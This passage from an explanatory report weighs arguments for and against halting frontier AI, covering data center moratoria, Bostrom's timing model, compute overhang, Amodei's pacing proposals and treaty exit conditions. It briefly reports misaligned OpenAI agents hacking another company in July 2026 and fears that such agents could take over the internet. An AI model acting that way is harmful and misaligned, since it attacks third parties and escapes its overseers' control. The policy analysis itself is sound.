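Forty out of 41 is a high proportion, but nine of the measures were not binding. The places that voted were also not a random sample, because people seldom organize a ballot measure unless someone wants to build a data center nearby. Still, polls suggest that opposition is widespread. Gallup found that 70% of Americans oppose AI data centers in their own communities (McGuireWoods (2026)), and in a Bowling Green State University poll, 71% of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new construction.

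### Moratoria outside the ballot box

The growth in local data center moratoria is clearer than their total number. Davis and Olson (2026), in *The $10 trillion AI buildout so far isn't stopping*, put the total at more than 300 by the end of October. Their chart, based on data collected by Michael Bommarito, shows 8 new moratoria in June 2025 and 173 in June 2026. Other counts are far lower. The Bipartisan Policy Center found 54 in July, and the National League of Cities found 76 places that had at least attempted a moratorium or ban, a figure that Route Fifty's *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds* (2026) describes as too low.

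Several counties have extended data center moratoria that were about to expire. Baltimore County added a year in September (Bansil (2026), in *5 things to know about data centers in Baltimore County*). Mendocino County, California, extended its moratorium to 2028 but exempted data centers below 3 megawatts. The supervisors worked out that threshold over lunch, and the one who voted no called it "not fully developed" (Coryell (2026), in *Mendocino County supervisors extend data center moratorium to 2028*). Bulloch County, Georgia, added six months on December 1 (Statesboro Herald's *Bulloch commissioners extend data center moratorium another 6 months* (2026)). Voters in Clarksville, Arkansas, and Mandan, North Dakota, were due to decide on further measures in December.

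Officials may extend a data center moratorium because the rules are hard to write, or because nobody has started writing them. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026) argues that a pause works only if officials use it to gather data and get companies to disclose more.

### Local costs as a reason to halt frontier AI

People can oppose a data center without having a view about AI's dangers. This helps politically, because people who disagree on other issues can vote the same way. But it also means that a company can meet the objections without changing its AI. A developer that paid for its own power plants, reused its cooling water and built well away from houses could still train a superintelligence there.

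In *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan*, written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen (2026) note that some developers have started offering credits toward household electricity bills, and that Amazon and Google have begun to drop the secrecy agreements they used to ask of local officials. They also compared the positions of 20 candidates for office before the election and found that nine wanted to pause data center construction and 11 wanted to put conditions on it. They worried much less about the second group, because a developer who meets a condition can keep building.

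The local harms from data centers therefore justify conditions on construction, and sometimes a pause while officials write those conditions or the grid expands to meet demand, but not a halt to frontier AI. The harms are moderate, governments can mostly reverse them, and they come from the electricity and water a data center uses rather than from how capable its models are.

### Effect on computing capacity

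Moratoriums passed for local reasons could still slow AI as a side effect, but so far they have hardly done so. In September SemiAnalysis estimated that local restrictions covered about 20 gigawatts of planned capacity but threatened to delay only 1.5. Most of the rest already had legal protection or wouldn't need the affected permit until the pause was over. In October, Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* reported that the estimate had risen to 2.3 gigawatts out of 21. SemiAnalysis expected 38 gigawatts to come online in 2027, so the three delayed projects amount to about three weeks of construction at that pace. The firm sells its forecasts to the industry, and most of the estimated delays haven't happened yet.

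State freezes could have a larger effect. The October estimate left out Texas's pause on environmental permits, and Texas accounts for close to 30% of the 62 gigawatts that SemiAnalysis expects the US to add in 2028. Oregon has stopped issuing air and water-discharge permits for data centers until July 2027. Construction has already started on most of the capacity planned for 2027 but not on most of that planned for 2028, so any large effect would probably appear in 2028 or later. That would be too late for anyone who shares Lifland and colleagues' view that AI may be able to do all white-collar work before then.

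Companies can also build elsewhere. Sanders's proposed national moratorium would stop them from moving to another state but not to another country, and OpenAI and its partners are already building a very large site in Abu Dhabi. Moving takes time, especially if the new site has to wait for power, so even a moratorium that only relocates construction can delay it. But a company short of computing power could limit its customers' use of existing models and keep training the next one. A shortage would hurt newcomers more than companies that already own large data centers.

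Researchers can't tell from the number of moratoria or abandoned proposals whether total capacity has fallen, since developers often look for power in several places for a single project. New York had requests for nearly 12 gigawatts waiting in May (DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026)), but SemiAnalysis estimates that Hochul's order has delayed less than one gigawatt. To measure the effect, researchers would have to compare the computing power in operation with forecasts made before the restrictions, and check whether the chips for each blocked project went somewhere else.

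They would also have to separate the effect of permits from shortages of equipment. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) traced that widely repeated claim to an article about America's dependence on Chinese electrical parts, not about local permit decisions. The clearest sign of an effect would be finished chips sitting in warehouses because their owners had secured power and equipment but had no permit to build. If buyers are still installing every chip that manufacturers can make, the moratoria have changed only where the chips go.

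## Accepting these risks as real but opposing a halt

Some people who expect AI to eliminate jobs, help terrorists or strengthen dictators still think a halt would be a mistake. Some argue that societies will have time to adapt. Others argue that a delay would lead to deaths, or would make AI more dangerous once the delay ended. The first argument is hard to combine with the others because it depends on AI changing the world slowly, while they are strongest if the change is fast.

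### AI as normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the best-known case for adapting to AI. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which took decades to change nearly everything. They expect AI to worsen inequality, surveillance and the concentration of power, and they think these dangers deserve more attention than an AI takeover.

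They distinguish between inventing a better AI method, building products with it, and getting people to use those products. Each stage has its own speed limit, and the last is often the slowest. The health-records company Epic built a tool for detecting sepsis that did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Failures like this make hospitals cautious. Learning from the real world also takes time. AlphaZero taught itself chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades because engineers had to expand road testing gradually to keep it safe.

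One argument against a halt on training is that it acts at the wrong stage. If harm comes mainly from use, regulators can step in after a method is invented and before it is widely adopted. After the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden plunge in share prices in which automated trading probably played a part, regulators introduced new circuit breakers, which interrupt trading when prices move too fast.

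The employment figures so far fit this account. But in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a 2026 follow-up, Kapoor and Narayanan accept that attackers can cause harm without waiting for organizations to slowly adopt AI. Their case on misuse therefore depends on strengthening defenses instead.

AI companies are another exception, since they can use a new model in their own research as soon as they have trained it. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that even a much better model has to pass through the slow stages before it affects anyone else. That is a good reply about accountants' jobs but a poor one about the OpenAI agents that hacked another company in July 2026, because no product had to spread through the economy before that hack.

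*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical essay from 2026, grants that AI's effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI like earlier technologies. It still opposes slowing down, arguing that adversaries would keep improving their means of attack while the West's defenses fell behind.

### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to invest in resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. In one of their examples, a model asked to write a persuasive email can't tell whether it is for marketing or fraud. They would therefore rely on spam filters, safer browsers and staff training, which also protect against fraudulent emails written without AI. To prevent bioweapons attacks, they would control materials and screen orders for synthetic DNA. They also recommend early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and mandatory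 reporting of AI accidents, all of which would help whether or not AI turns out to be a normal technology.

They contrast this with nonproliferation, which limits who can obtain powerful AI through licenses, export controls or bans on publishing weights. They object that nonproliferation gives power to whoever sets the limits and that it relies on a single defense. If someone found a much cheaper way to train models, a country that had counted on keeping them scarce would have little else to protect it. A halt has the same weakness unless governments use the time to build other defenses.

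Kapoor and Narayanan also point to earlier attempts at restriction. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software and criminally investigated a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations undid most of the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking. The precedent is less useful for biology, where a single mistake could kill millions of people before anyone reversed the policy.

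Kapoor and Narayanan object on political principle that a state shouldn't limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This objection is strongest against a halt that depends on the takeover argument. Fewer people deny that AI could help a terrorist or put clerks out of work, so a law based on those harms is easier to justify to the public. However, they also demand stronger reasons for a restriction when a less restrictive alternative exists, as it does for most of those harms.

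### The lives and income that a delay would cost

About 170,000 people die every day. If superintelligence could prevent nearly all of these deaths, each year of delay would cost up to 62 million lives. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, therefore compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal. (Nick Bostrom is the philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* made many people take AI takeover seriously.)

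He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and would have about 1,400 if medicine kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. If launching superintelligence now carries a risk *x* of killing everyone, launching it gives people a longer expected life than never launching it when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, which is true for any risk below 97%.

People could also wait while researchers make AI safer. In Bostrom's basic model, the wait that maximizes expected years of life is

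*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

where *p* is the risk from launching today and *r* is the rate at which safety research reduces it. The yearly chance of dying is *m*₀ before superintelligence (1 in 40) and *m*₁ afterwards (1 in 1,400). If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best wait is zero. The formula gives these results:

| Risk today | Falls 1% a year | Falls 10% a year | Falls 50% a year | Falls 90% a year |
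|---|---|---|---|---|
| **5%** | No wait | No wait | 7 months | 8 months |
| **20%** | No wait | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| **50%** | No wait | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |

A long wait is worthwhile only if the risk is high and falls at a moderate rate. If the risk barely falls, people die while they wait and gain almost nothing, and if it falls very quickly, a short wait is enough.

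Bostrom doesn't oppose every pause. He expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have a system capable of superintelligence, because they can then study the system itself. In his more detailed models, the best course is often to reach that point quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment. He also worries that pausing too early would seem pointless and make people less willing to pause again when it mattered. He says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

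For someone who has set takeover aside, the risk of extinction is small, so the formula gives little or no wait, but it leaves out most of the harms that person cares about. Bostrom does allow for changes in the quality of life, so his method can be used to estimate how bad life under a permanent dictatorship would have to be before people were better off never having built superintelligence. If superintelligence extended the time they had left from 40 years to 1,400, their quality of life would have to fall to 1/35 of its current level. If it extended that time only to 60 years, a drop of one third would be enough. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on the 1,400 years.

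A temporary halt also does much less harm than never building superintelligence. In this model, each year of delay gives the average person about a 2.5% chance of dying before the cures arrive. A one-year halt would be justified if it lowered the chance of a disaster as bad as everyone's death by about 2.5 percentage points, or of one half as bad by about 5. Nobody has good estimates, but an advocate could plausibly claim that a halt would reduce the risk of a permanent dictatorship or an engineered pandemic by that much, while higher electricity bills are clearly too small a harm to justify a halt this way.

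The model includes only the interests of people who already exist. Bostrom notes that in earlier work, which gave weight to future generations, he found that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they lowered the risk of extinction. Commenters on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that people care about more than their own years of life, including their children's happiness and living in a world they understand. Bostrom thinks concern for children, which favors waiting, is roughly balanced by concern for aging parents. He offers no similar answer about a world people understand, which is close to what those who fear gradual disempowerment want to preserve. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström, who is 58 and doubts that he will live to 65 if the race continues, calls Bostrom's position accelerationism and finds it abhorrent.

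Dario Amodei of Anthropic also points to the lives AI could save. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he writes that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Delay would cost income too. If AI eventually raised productivity by 15%, as Goldman Sachs assumes, it would add about $4.5 trillion a year to a $30 trillion economy. But much of that gain could come from existing models, which a halt on training would leave in use.

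Narayanan and Kapoor's account weakens the argument from delay. If new treatments still need years of trials, and businesses take decades to reorganize around AI, a two-year halt on training would postpone fewer benefits than Bostrom's figures imply. It would also prevent less harm during those two years.

### Progress that builds up during a pause

In her 2023 essay *AI pause will likely backfire*, Nora Belrose warns that a pause could end in a sudden jump in capabilities, which is known as the overhang objection. Suppose a law stops companies from training stronger models for two years, but chipmakers and researchers continue their work. If the chips a company can buy for a given sum become 1.4 times as powerful each year, and algorithms become three times as efficient, the same budget buys 4.2 times as much effective computing power after one year and nearly 18 times as much after two.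 When the law expires, the company can use the whole increase at once, and nobody will have experience with the models in between. Bostrom repeats the objection in 2026 and adds a worse case, in which the pause lasts until dangerous models can run on home computers and no government can control them.

Companies would end up no further ahead than if they had never paused, and probably somewhat behind, because they would have had no new models to learn from and less revenue to spend on chips. The pause would still delay every level of capability, but people would have less time to adjust between one level and the next.

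If the law also stopped research on algorithms, as MIRI's draft treaty would, the same budget would buy only about twice as much training after two years. Governments could also raise a training limit in steps instead of lifting it all at once.

Anyone who rejects sudden jumps in capability has little reason to fear an overhang, a jump that follows the end of a halt. If progress depends on long experiments and new data centers, companies would resume at about their old pace. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI methods could improve suddenly, but deny that this would suddenly change the economy. Employers would take years to adopt the models that came after a pause, as they are with today's. An opponent of a halt who argues that slow adoption makes jumps harmless can't consistently warn that a halt would cause one. The warning still applies to hackers and rival armies, who could use a much better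 model soon after its release.

In the same 2023 debate, Matthew Barnett warned that a pause might never end. Bostrom describes how this could happen. If the people in charge are never very old or very sick, they may always prefer to wait a few more decades, and their successors may feel the same. Lawmakers can reduce this danger by setting an expiry date, but companies could then prepare for that date and all resume at once. Ending the halt when a set condition is met, rather than on a set date, avoids the rush, but a government that wanted to keep the halt could insist that the condition had not been met.

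Supporters of a pause in 2023 also had trouble saying what they would do with the time. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense then, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls current models a gold mine for safety research, and believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Belrose had argued that researchers need experience with advancing models to make them safe, and by 2026 they had much more of that experience.

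### Slowing down without stopping

In late July 2026, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other developers published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,224 signatures when Mowshowitz discussed it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The employees wrote that society "may need the option to buy time" to address new risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight (quoted in Reece, 2026). They said the world lacks tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them.

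The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the letter calls for neither a stop nor a pause. The employees wanted governments to be able to slow AI later. Both supporters and opponents of a halt can agree to that, though they would still have to settle when governments should use that ability. The letter also reflects a problem described in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Many people at the leading companies think a slowdown may be necessary, but any company that slowed down alone would put itself at a disadvantage.

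Amodei used the letter's phrase in his September essay. He argued for slowing down because AI had started to speed up its own development and because OpenAI's July incident had shown what a group of misaligned agents could do. He feared that a more capable group might take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He wanted independent evaluators working inside every frontier company, common limits among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt to coordinate with China.

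On November 30 Amodei proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would require risk assessments, testing and audits, place evaluators inside companies, and let the government block risky training. It would also limit how quickly a company could use a new model to help build the next. Parekh (2026), citing Reuters, reports that Amodei wants a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait and has delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, writes that the delay was mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve alignment.

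If a company trained a new frontier model every 120 days, a 90-day wait would keep each model out of this research for three quarters of the time before its successor arrived, and a 14-day wait for about an eighth. Staff could use the previous model in the meantime, so research would slow by less than these fractions. The wait therefore restricts use inside the company. It comes at about the stage when Bostrom expects a pause to be most valuable, after a model exists but before its owner makes full use of it. Blocking a risky training run goes further, since it amounts to a halt for one project.

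Amodei rejects a general halt as "infeasible and undesirable". He says authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and companies can build AI safely. His point about authoritarian states counts against a halt by democracies alone, but not against one that China joined and inspectors could verify. His belief that AI can be safe mostly addresses fears about misuse and loss of control. Workers could still lose their jobs to safe AI, and in June he proposed separate measures for them, including wage insurance, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The AI Futures Project wants a much longer delay, with superintelligence postponed until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

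### The charge of regulatory capture

Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". The term refers to companies shaping regulation to suit themselves, often by supporting rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Anthropic has an obvious interest in such rules. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) observed in September that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. He agrees with Amodei that competition makes AI more dangerous, but doubts that the industry should police itself.

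The charge fits some parts of the plan better than others. A large company can pay for audits and resident evaluators more easily than a new one. If the law followed Anthropic's version, which applies only to models that advance the frontier, the waiting period would mainly burden the leaders. Amodei also wants states to be able to pass stricter laws in most areas, and says obeying the new rules should not protect companies from lawsuits. A company that mainly wanted protection would have reason to ask for the opposite. In any case, lawmakers can judge each rule by its effects, and could exempt small developers whose models are far behind the frontier.

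Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports much of the proposed legislation but criticizes Anthropic from the other side. Amodei argues that a leading company can raise standards across the industry by example. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic's racing to stay ahead also makes its rivals race, and that even its own safety standards are "woefully inadequate". Both critics can cite the gap between 14 days and 60 to 90 days, although a company that waited 90 days alone could lose most of its lead.

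### What adaptation takes for granted

Supporters of a halt reply that people can adapt only while their institutions work and their mistakes can be undone. Circuit breakers were a good response to the Flash Crash because regulators still had authority over the stock exchanges and most of the lost value came back the same day. A society that had let AI run its government, or whose ruler no longer needed anyone's cooperation, might not be able to correct its mistake.

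Kapoor and Narayanan supply some of the evidence against their own position. Resilience requires Congress to pass laws and spend money, agencies to work together, and thousands of hospitals, schools and utilities to improve their defenses. They admit that the US government isn't known for being good at this and has done little so far. They fear that if it doesn't improve, it will be forced into harsher but less effective restrictions on AI. The rise in cyberattacks in autumn 2026 shows the difficulty, since most victims could have protected themselves with measures security experts already recommended.

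Narayanan and Kapoor cautiously favor releasing more models openly, which would spread power and help defenders. They also want governments to be ready to change course if AI develops differently from what they expect, but that would come too late for models that people had already downloaded.

This reply supports a halt only for harms that would damage institutions or be irreversible. A government doesn't need to stop AI to protect laid-off clerks if it can raise unemployment benefits next year. Distrust of institutions also doesn't always favor a halt. A president might be able to stop American companies by emergency order, which is easier than persuading thousands of hospitals to update their software. But a worldwide halt would require governments that have struggled to coordinate their own agencies to negotiate a treaty, inspect one another's data centers and agree on when to let training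 resume.

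## Whether several moderate risks add up to a case for a halt

Several risks could together justify halting frontier AI even if critics are right that none of them does so alone. Engineered pandemics, coups, war, mass unemployment and the gradual loss of human influence may each be too unlikely to justify a halt. But a single halt might make all of them less likely, and the world would bear its drawbacks only once. Suppose a government would accept those drawbacks if the halt lowered the chance of a disaster by at least five percentage points. A halt that lowered each of the five risks by one and a half points would not meet that threshold for any one of them, but the reductions would add up to seven and a half points.

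### How smaller harms could combine

The harms might also make one another worse. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) calls a risk decisive if one abrupt event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence, would cause human extinction or irreversible decline. An accumulative risk leads to the same result through smaller disruptions, which gradually weaken society until a shock causes an irreversible collapse.

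Her main example is set in 2040. Fake videos and personalized propaganda have made rational public debate almost impossible, surveillance has eroded trust in governments, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then a cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. A healthier society might have recovered, but in this one unstable markets crash, people riot, and governments are too busy with their own crises to cooperate. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

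One objection is that earlier civilizations collapsed without humanity dying out. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected and points to how quickly Covid-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that shocks spread, but it is also an example of recovery, since most economies were growing again by 2021.

The way harms interact can change which policies look useful. Suppose a major cyberattack would have a 1% chance of causing a permanent collapse in a healthy society and a 10% chance in a badly weakened one, and that society has a 20% chance of being badly weakened when the attack comes. The overall chance of collapse is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8%. A halt that cut the chance of a weakened society to 10% would lower the total to 1.9%, even if it did nothing to stop hackers. But backup power and emergency planning might do as much. If they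 halved a weakened society's chance of collapse to 5%, the total would be 1.8%.

Kasirzadeh recommends centralized control for decisive risks, similar to the controls on nuclear weapons. For accumulative risks, she recommends a network of regulators instead of a halt. The regulators would monitor different sectors and share what they find. This fits her scenario, in which most of the damage comes from AI already in use in homes, markets and police forces. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) extends the idea to everyday conversations with chatbots, which could do harm through repetition even if no single exchange broke a rule. A halt on training would leave those chatbots in use.

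### The arithmetic of five risks

Kasirzadeh admits that nobody has good methods for calculating how interacting risks combine. The calculation is easy if the risks are independent, meaning that one disaster doesn't change the chance of another. The chance that at least one happens is

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ)

where each *p* is the chance of one disaster. Multiplying the brackets gives the chance of avoiding them all.

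Suppose there are five risks of 3% each. The numbers in this table are invented:

| Policy | Chance of each disaster | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 3% | 14.1% |
| A halt that halves each risk | 1.5% | 7.3% |
| Narrower measures against each risk | 1% | 4.9% |
| Both | 0.5% | 2.5% |

Compared with doing nothing, the halt lowers the risk by 6.8 percentage points, enough to pass the government's test. But the narrower measures lower it by 9.2 points. If the government would adopt those anyway, adding a halt lowers the risk by only another 2.4 points, too little to pass the test. An advocate of a halt therefore has to compare it with the best alternative package.

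People are bad at choosing between measures when any one of several disasters would be fatal. In *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025) had 783 Americans divide an imaginary $100 million among projects to prevent three independent disasters. The participants spread the money too evenly and gave too little to the disasters that humanity was least likely to survive. Other participants did no better when the researchers did part of the calculation for them. Elga and colleagues suggest showing decision-makers complete packages of measures, each labeled with how much it would reduce the total risk. However, five independent risks of 3% each combine to 14.1%, close to the 15% found by adding them, so with risks this small, combining them is easier than working out what each package would achieve.

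The best reply for an advocate of a halt is that legislatures may never pass the whole package. Suppose each of the five narrower measures needs its own law, and each law has an even chance of passing. The overall risk is then 9.6%, compared with 7.3% under a halt. But a legislature might reject the halt too, which would leave the risk at 14.1%. In this example, the halt would need about a two-in-three chance of passing to do as well as trying to pass the five narrower laws separately.

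### Where the calculation goes wrong

The formula doesn't account for how bad each disaster is. Higher electricity bills are almost certain somewhere, so including them would push the chance of "at least one harm" close to 100% and make every policy look useless. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* separates the chance of a catastrophe from the chance that people could never recover from it. If one catastrophe in ten were permanent, the 14.1% would include only a 1.4% chance of permanent loss. A government could weight each harm by its severity, but people who disagree about the value of self-government, for instance, would choose different weights.

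The risks also share causes. Very fast progress in AI would leave less time to retrain workers, improve DNA screening and reassure rival governments. If there is a 15% chance of very fast progress, and each of the five disasters has a 20% chance of happening in that case and no chance otherwise, each is still a 3% risk. But compared with independent risks of the same size, the chance of at least one disaster falls from 14.1% to 10.1%, while the chance of two or more rises from 0.8% to 3.9%. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) proves more generally that when events tend to occur together, the chance of at least one is no higher, and the chance of all of them no lower, than if they were independent. Shared causes therefore give anyone who fears Kasirzadeh's scenario more reason to worry about several disasters at once.

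The case for a halt is stronger if the risks share a cause, such as very fast progress. A halt that made such progress half as likely would then halve the chance of one disaster and the chance of several. Narrower measures might all fail for the same reason, such as government neglect. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) illustrates this with ten safety techniques that each have a 10% chance of failing. All ten would fail together 10% of the time if the same problem defeated every technique, but only once in ten billion times if the failures were independent.

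Some of the arguments rest on conflicting assumptions. A coup using AI requires systems that obey the plotters, while in gradual disempowerment people might slowly lose control to AI that obeys nobody. Each estimate has to include the chance that its assumptions are true. Otherwise, combining the two estimates overstates the total risk, as it does for coups and AI takeover. The same mistake is possible with the speed of progress, since the argument from war is strongest if AI improves quickly, while gradual disempowerment assumes step-by-step change.

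A halt could also increase some of the risks. It would give officials new power over computing, and disputes about compliance might lead to war. If a halt halved four of the five risks but raised the fifth from 3% to 8%, the total would be 13.4%, hardly better than doing nothing, and if the fifth rose to 9%, the total would be worse. Matthew Barnett argues in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* that this danger grows with time. As chips and algorithms improved, more people could afford to train advanced AI, and he thinks a ban lasting more than a few decades would probably require a worldwide police state. A halt of two or three years wouldn't, so the calculation depends partly on how long the halt would last.

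### When a halt with several reasons should end

A halt justified by five risks could last a very long time if it continued until people had dealt with all five. Even with an 80% chance of solving each problem within ten years, the chance of solving all five in that time would be only 33%, assuming the problems were independent.

Governments could instead end the halt when the total risk is low enough. With a limit of 5%, they could resume training after cutting four of the risks to 0.5% each, even if the fifth was still 3%, because the total would be 4.9%. People who had supported the halt because of the fifth risk would feel cheated.

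Lennart Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examines how a treaty could handle this. He assumes that NATO's members and China have agreed to cap training compute, and asks what should be true before they raise the cap. He calls this a relaxation condition, and judges possible conditions by four criteria, in order of importance:

1. Accuracy: the condition reflects whether the risks have really fallen, even if companies try to meet it on paper or opponents of AI try to prevent anyone from meeting it.
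2. Preservation of sovereignty: each country keeps a plausible way out if its view of the risks changes.
3. Verifiability: everyone can tell when the condition has been met.
4. Precedent: similar conditions have worked in earlier treaties.

None of the conditions he considers does well on all four. These are his ratings for five of them:

| Condition | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
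|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A global AI development project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Progress in safety research and society's preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

The rating for incidents looks generous. Finke himself says that a quiet period under a cap would be far from proof that stronger models were safe, and that someone who wanted to keep the halt could cause incidents deliberately.

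Earlier treaties offer little guidance on when a halt should end. Finke surveyed nine, on arms control and the environment, and none includes criteria for judging that the treaty has achieved its purpose and can end. Most include only a procedure for a dissatisfied country to leave. The United States used such a clause in 2002 to withdraw from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited missile defenses. The lack of criteria matters more for a moratorium on AI, because most people who propose one want it to end eventually, whereas hardly anyone wants a treaty such as the Biological Weapons Convention to end.

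Finke recommends starting a halt before settling the conditions for relaxing it. The agreement would last five years, while a new organization worked out conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic changes in society. If the member countries couldn't agree on the conditions by then, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. A country could withdraw at four months' notice because of extraordinary events, such as a country outside the treaty catching up. Finke chose four months because the fastest-built frontier data center took about that long. His model is the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, whose members promised research first and added binding limits two years later, but he would impose the limits at the start and leave only the conditions for relaxing them until later.

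This would let governments act before they agree on everything, but a government that wanted to resume training could reject every proposal for five years and then refuse an extension. Finke suggests letting a chosen group of members decide instead of all of them, which would weaken a single country's veto. The larger difficulty is that governments can't write an accurate condition unless they agree on why they are halting AI, not just that they should.

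### Allies who disagree about the end

The moratorium on commercial whaling began without that agreement. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission (IWC) voted by a three-quarters majority to set catch limits to zero from the 1986 season, according to *Whither Whaling?*. The IWC's *The 'moratorium'* attributes the decision partly to uncertain science and partly to disagreement over whether whaling was acceptable at all. The wording implied that better science might allow some hunting to resume.

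The commission's scientists spent more than eight years developing a method for setting safe catch limits. In 1993 the commission declined to adopt it, although its scientific committee had supported it unanimously. The committee's chairman, Philip Hammond, resigned and said the commission's reasons had "nothing to do with science", as The Independent's *Head of whaling body quits over 'political move'* reported. The commission later accepted the method but also required an inspection scheme. Its members then argued about costs, DNA records and animal welfare until the talks reached an impasse in 2006. Norway had already resumed commercial whaling in 1993, as EBSCO's *Norway Resumes Whaling in Defiance of International Ban* describes.

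Barnett warns that people who fear for their jobs, or prefer the status quo, might prolong an AI pause that others had meant to be temporary. He cites Germany's 2011 moratorium on nuclear power, which was supposed to last three months but became part of a permanent phase-out.

How long a halt lasts also depends on the voting rules. Suppose three groups each hold a third of the seats in a legislature. One wants a halt until biological safeguards are ready, another until displaced workers have income support, and the third until voters approve superintelligence in a referendum. All three vote to start the halt. If a simple majority can end it, the halt lasts until two groups are satisfied. If ending it takes three-quarters of the votes, as with the whaling moratorium, it lasts until all three are satisfied. But if the halt expires unless three-quarters vote to renew it, it ends as soon as any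 one group is satisfied.

The data center moratorium that Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez proposed would last until Congress passed a law expressly ending it, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. Under Finke's plan, the halt would end unless governments agreed to continue it. People who fully agree on the dangers could still disagree about which default is safer.

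A halt can end before every reason for it has disappeared. Once a narrower law can control a risk with fewer drawbacks, that risk is no longer a good reason to keep the halt, even if some danger remains. A government could let training resume when biological safeguards were ready, while keeping separate laws that tax AI profits and forbid the police to use AI-controlled weapons. The groups that wanted those laws would have good reason to insist on them before the halt began, because they would lose much of their bargaining power once their allies were satisfied.

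## Whether to stop training or to restrict release and use

Governments could pass some of these separate laws instead of a halt, because different harms begin at different stages. A developer trains a model, uses it internally, may give limited access to chosen customers, and then releases it to the public. Some developers also publish the weights. A halt prevents training, and so prevents every harm and every benefit the model could bring. A lawmaker therefore has good reason to act at the latest stage at which a law would still prevent the harm.

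### Where each harm begins

This table assumes that nobody steals the weights:

| Reason for a halt | Harm first becomes possible | Latest stage at which a government can prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| **Gradual disempowerment** | Public release | Public release, until people can no longer do without the model |
| **Misuse** | Limited access | Public release, before anyone publishes the weights |
| **Concentrated power** | Internal use | Internal use if outsiders can inspect it, otherwise training |
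| **War** | Training | Training |
| **Job loss** | Limited access | Public release |
| **Lack of consent** | Training or public release, depending on what people have a right to refuse | The same stage, before it begins |

People lose influence gradually as thousands of employers, courts and ministries adopt a model, mostly after its public release. Governments can still respond at that stage, for example by limiting which decisions officials may delegate to it, as long as enough people still know how to do the work themselves. Responding is harder if the model's weights have been published.

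A business could replace staff as soon as it gets limited access to a model, but job losses on a national scale require the model to be sold widely. Even then, governments can make up lost income with payments. They can't restore workers' bargaining power as easily, so anyone worried about losing it has to act by the same deadline as for gradual disempowerment.

Most people who might misuse a model can't do so until the developer gives outsiders access. A malicious employee could act sooner, but a company can watch its staff more closely than millions of customers. The developer can filter requests and close accounts until it publishes the weights.

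A chief executive or general who wants to seize power doesn't need to release the model, so a rule about release wouldn't stop him. To prevent that, outsiders would have to inspect how the company or army uses the model internally. If they can't, or if the plotters control the inspectors, training is the last stage at which anyone can prevent the coup.

The risk of war has to be addressed earliest, because a rival may attack over what it expects a training run to produce. The owner can't reassure the rival by promising to use the model peacefully, since the owner could break that promise in a day.

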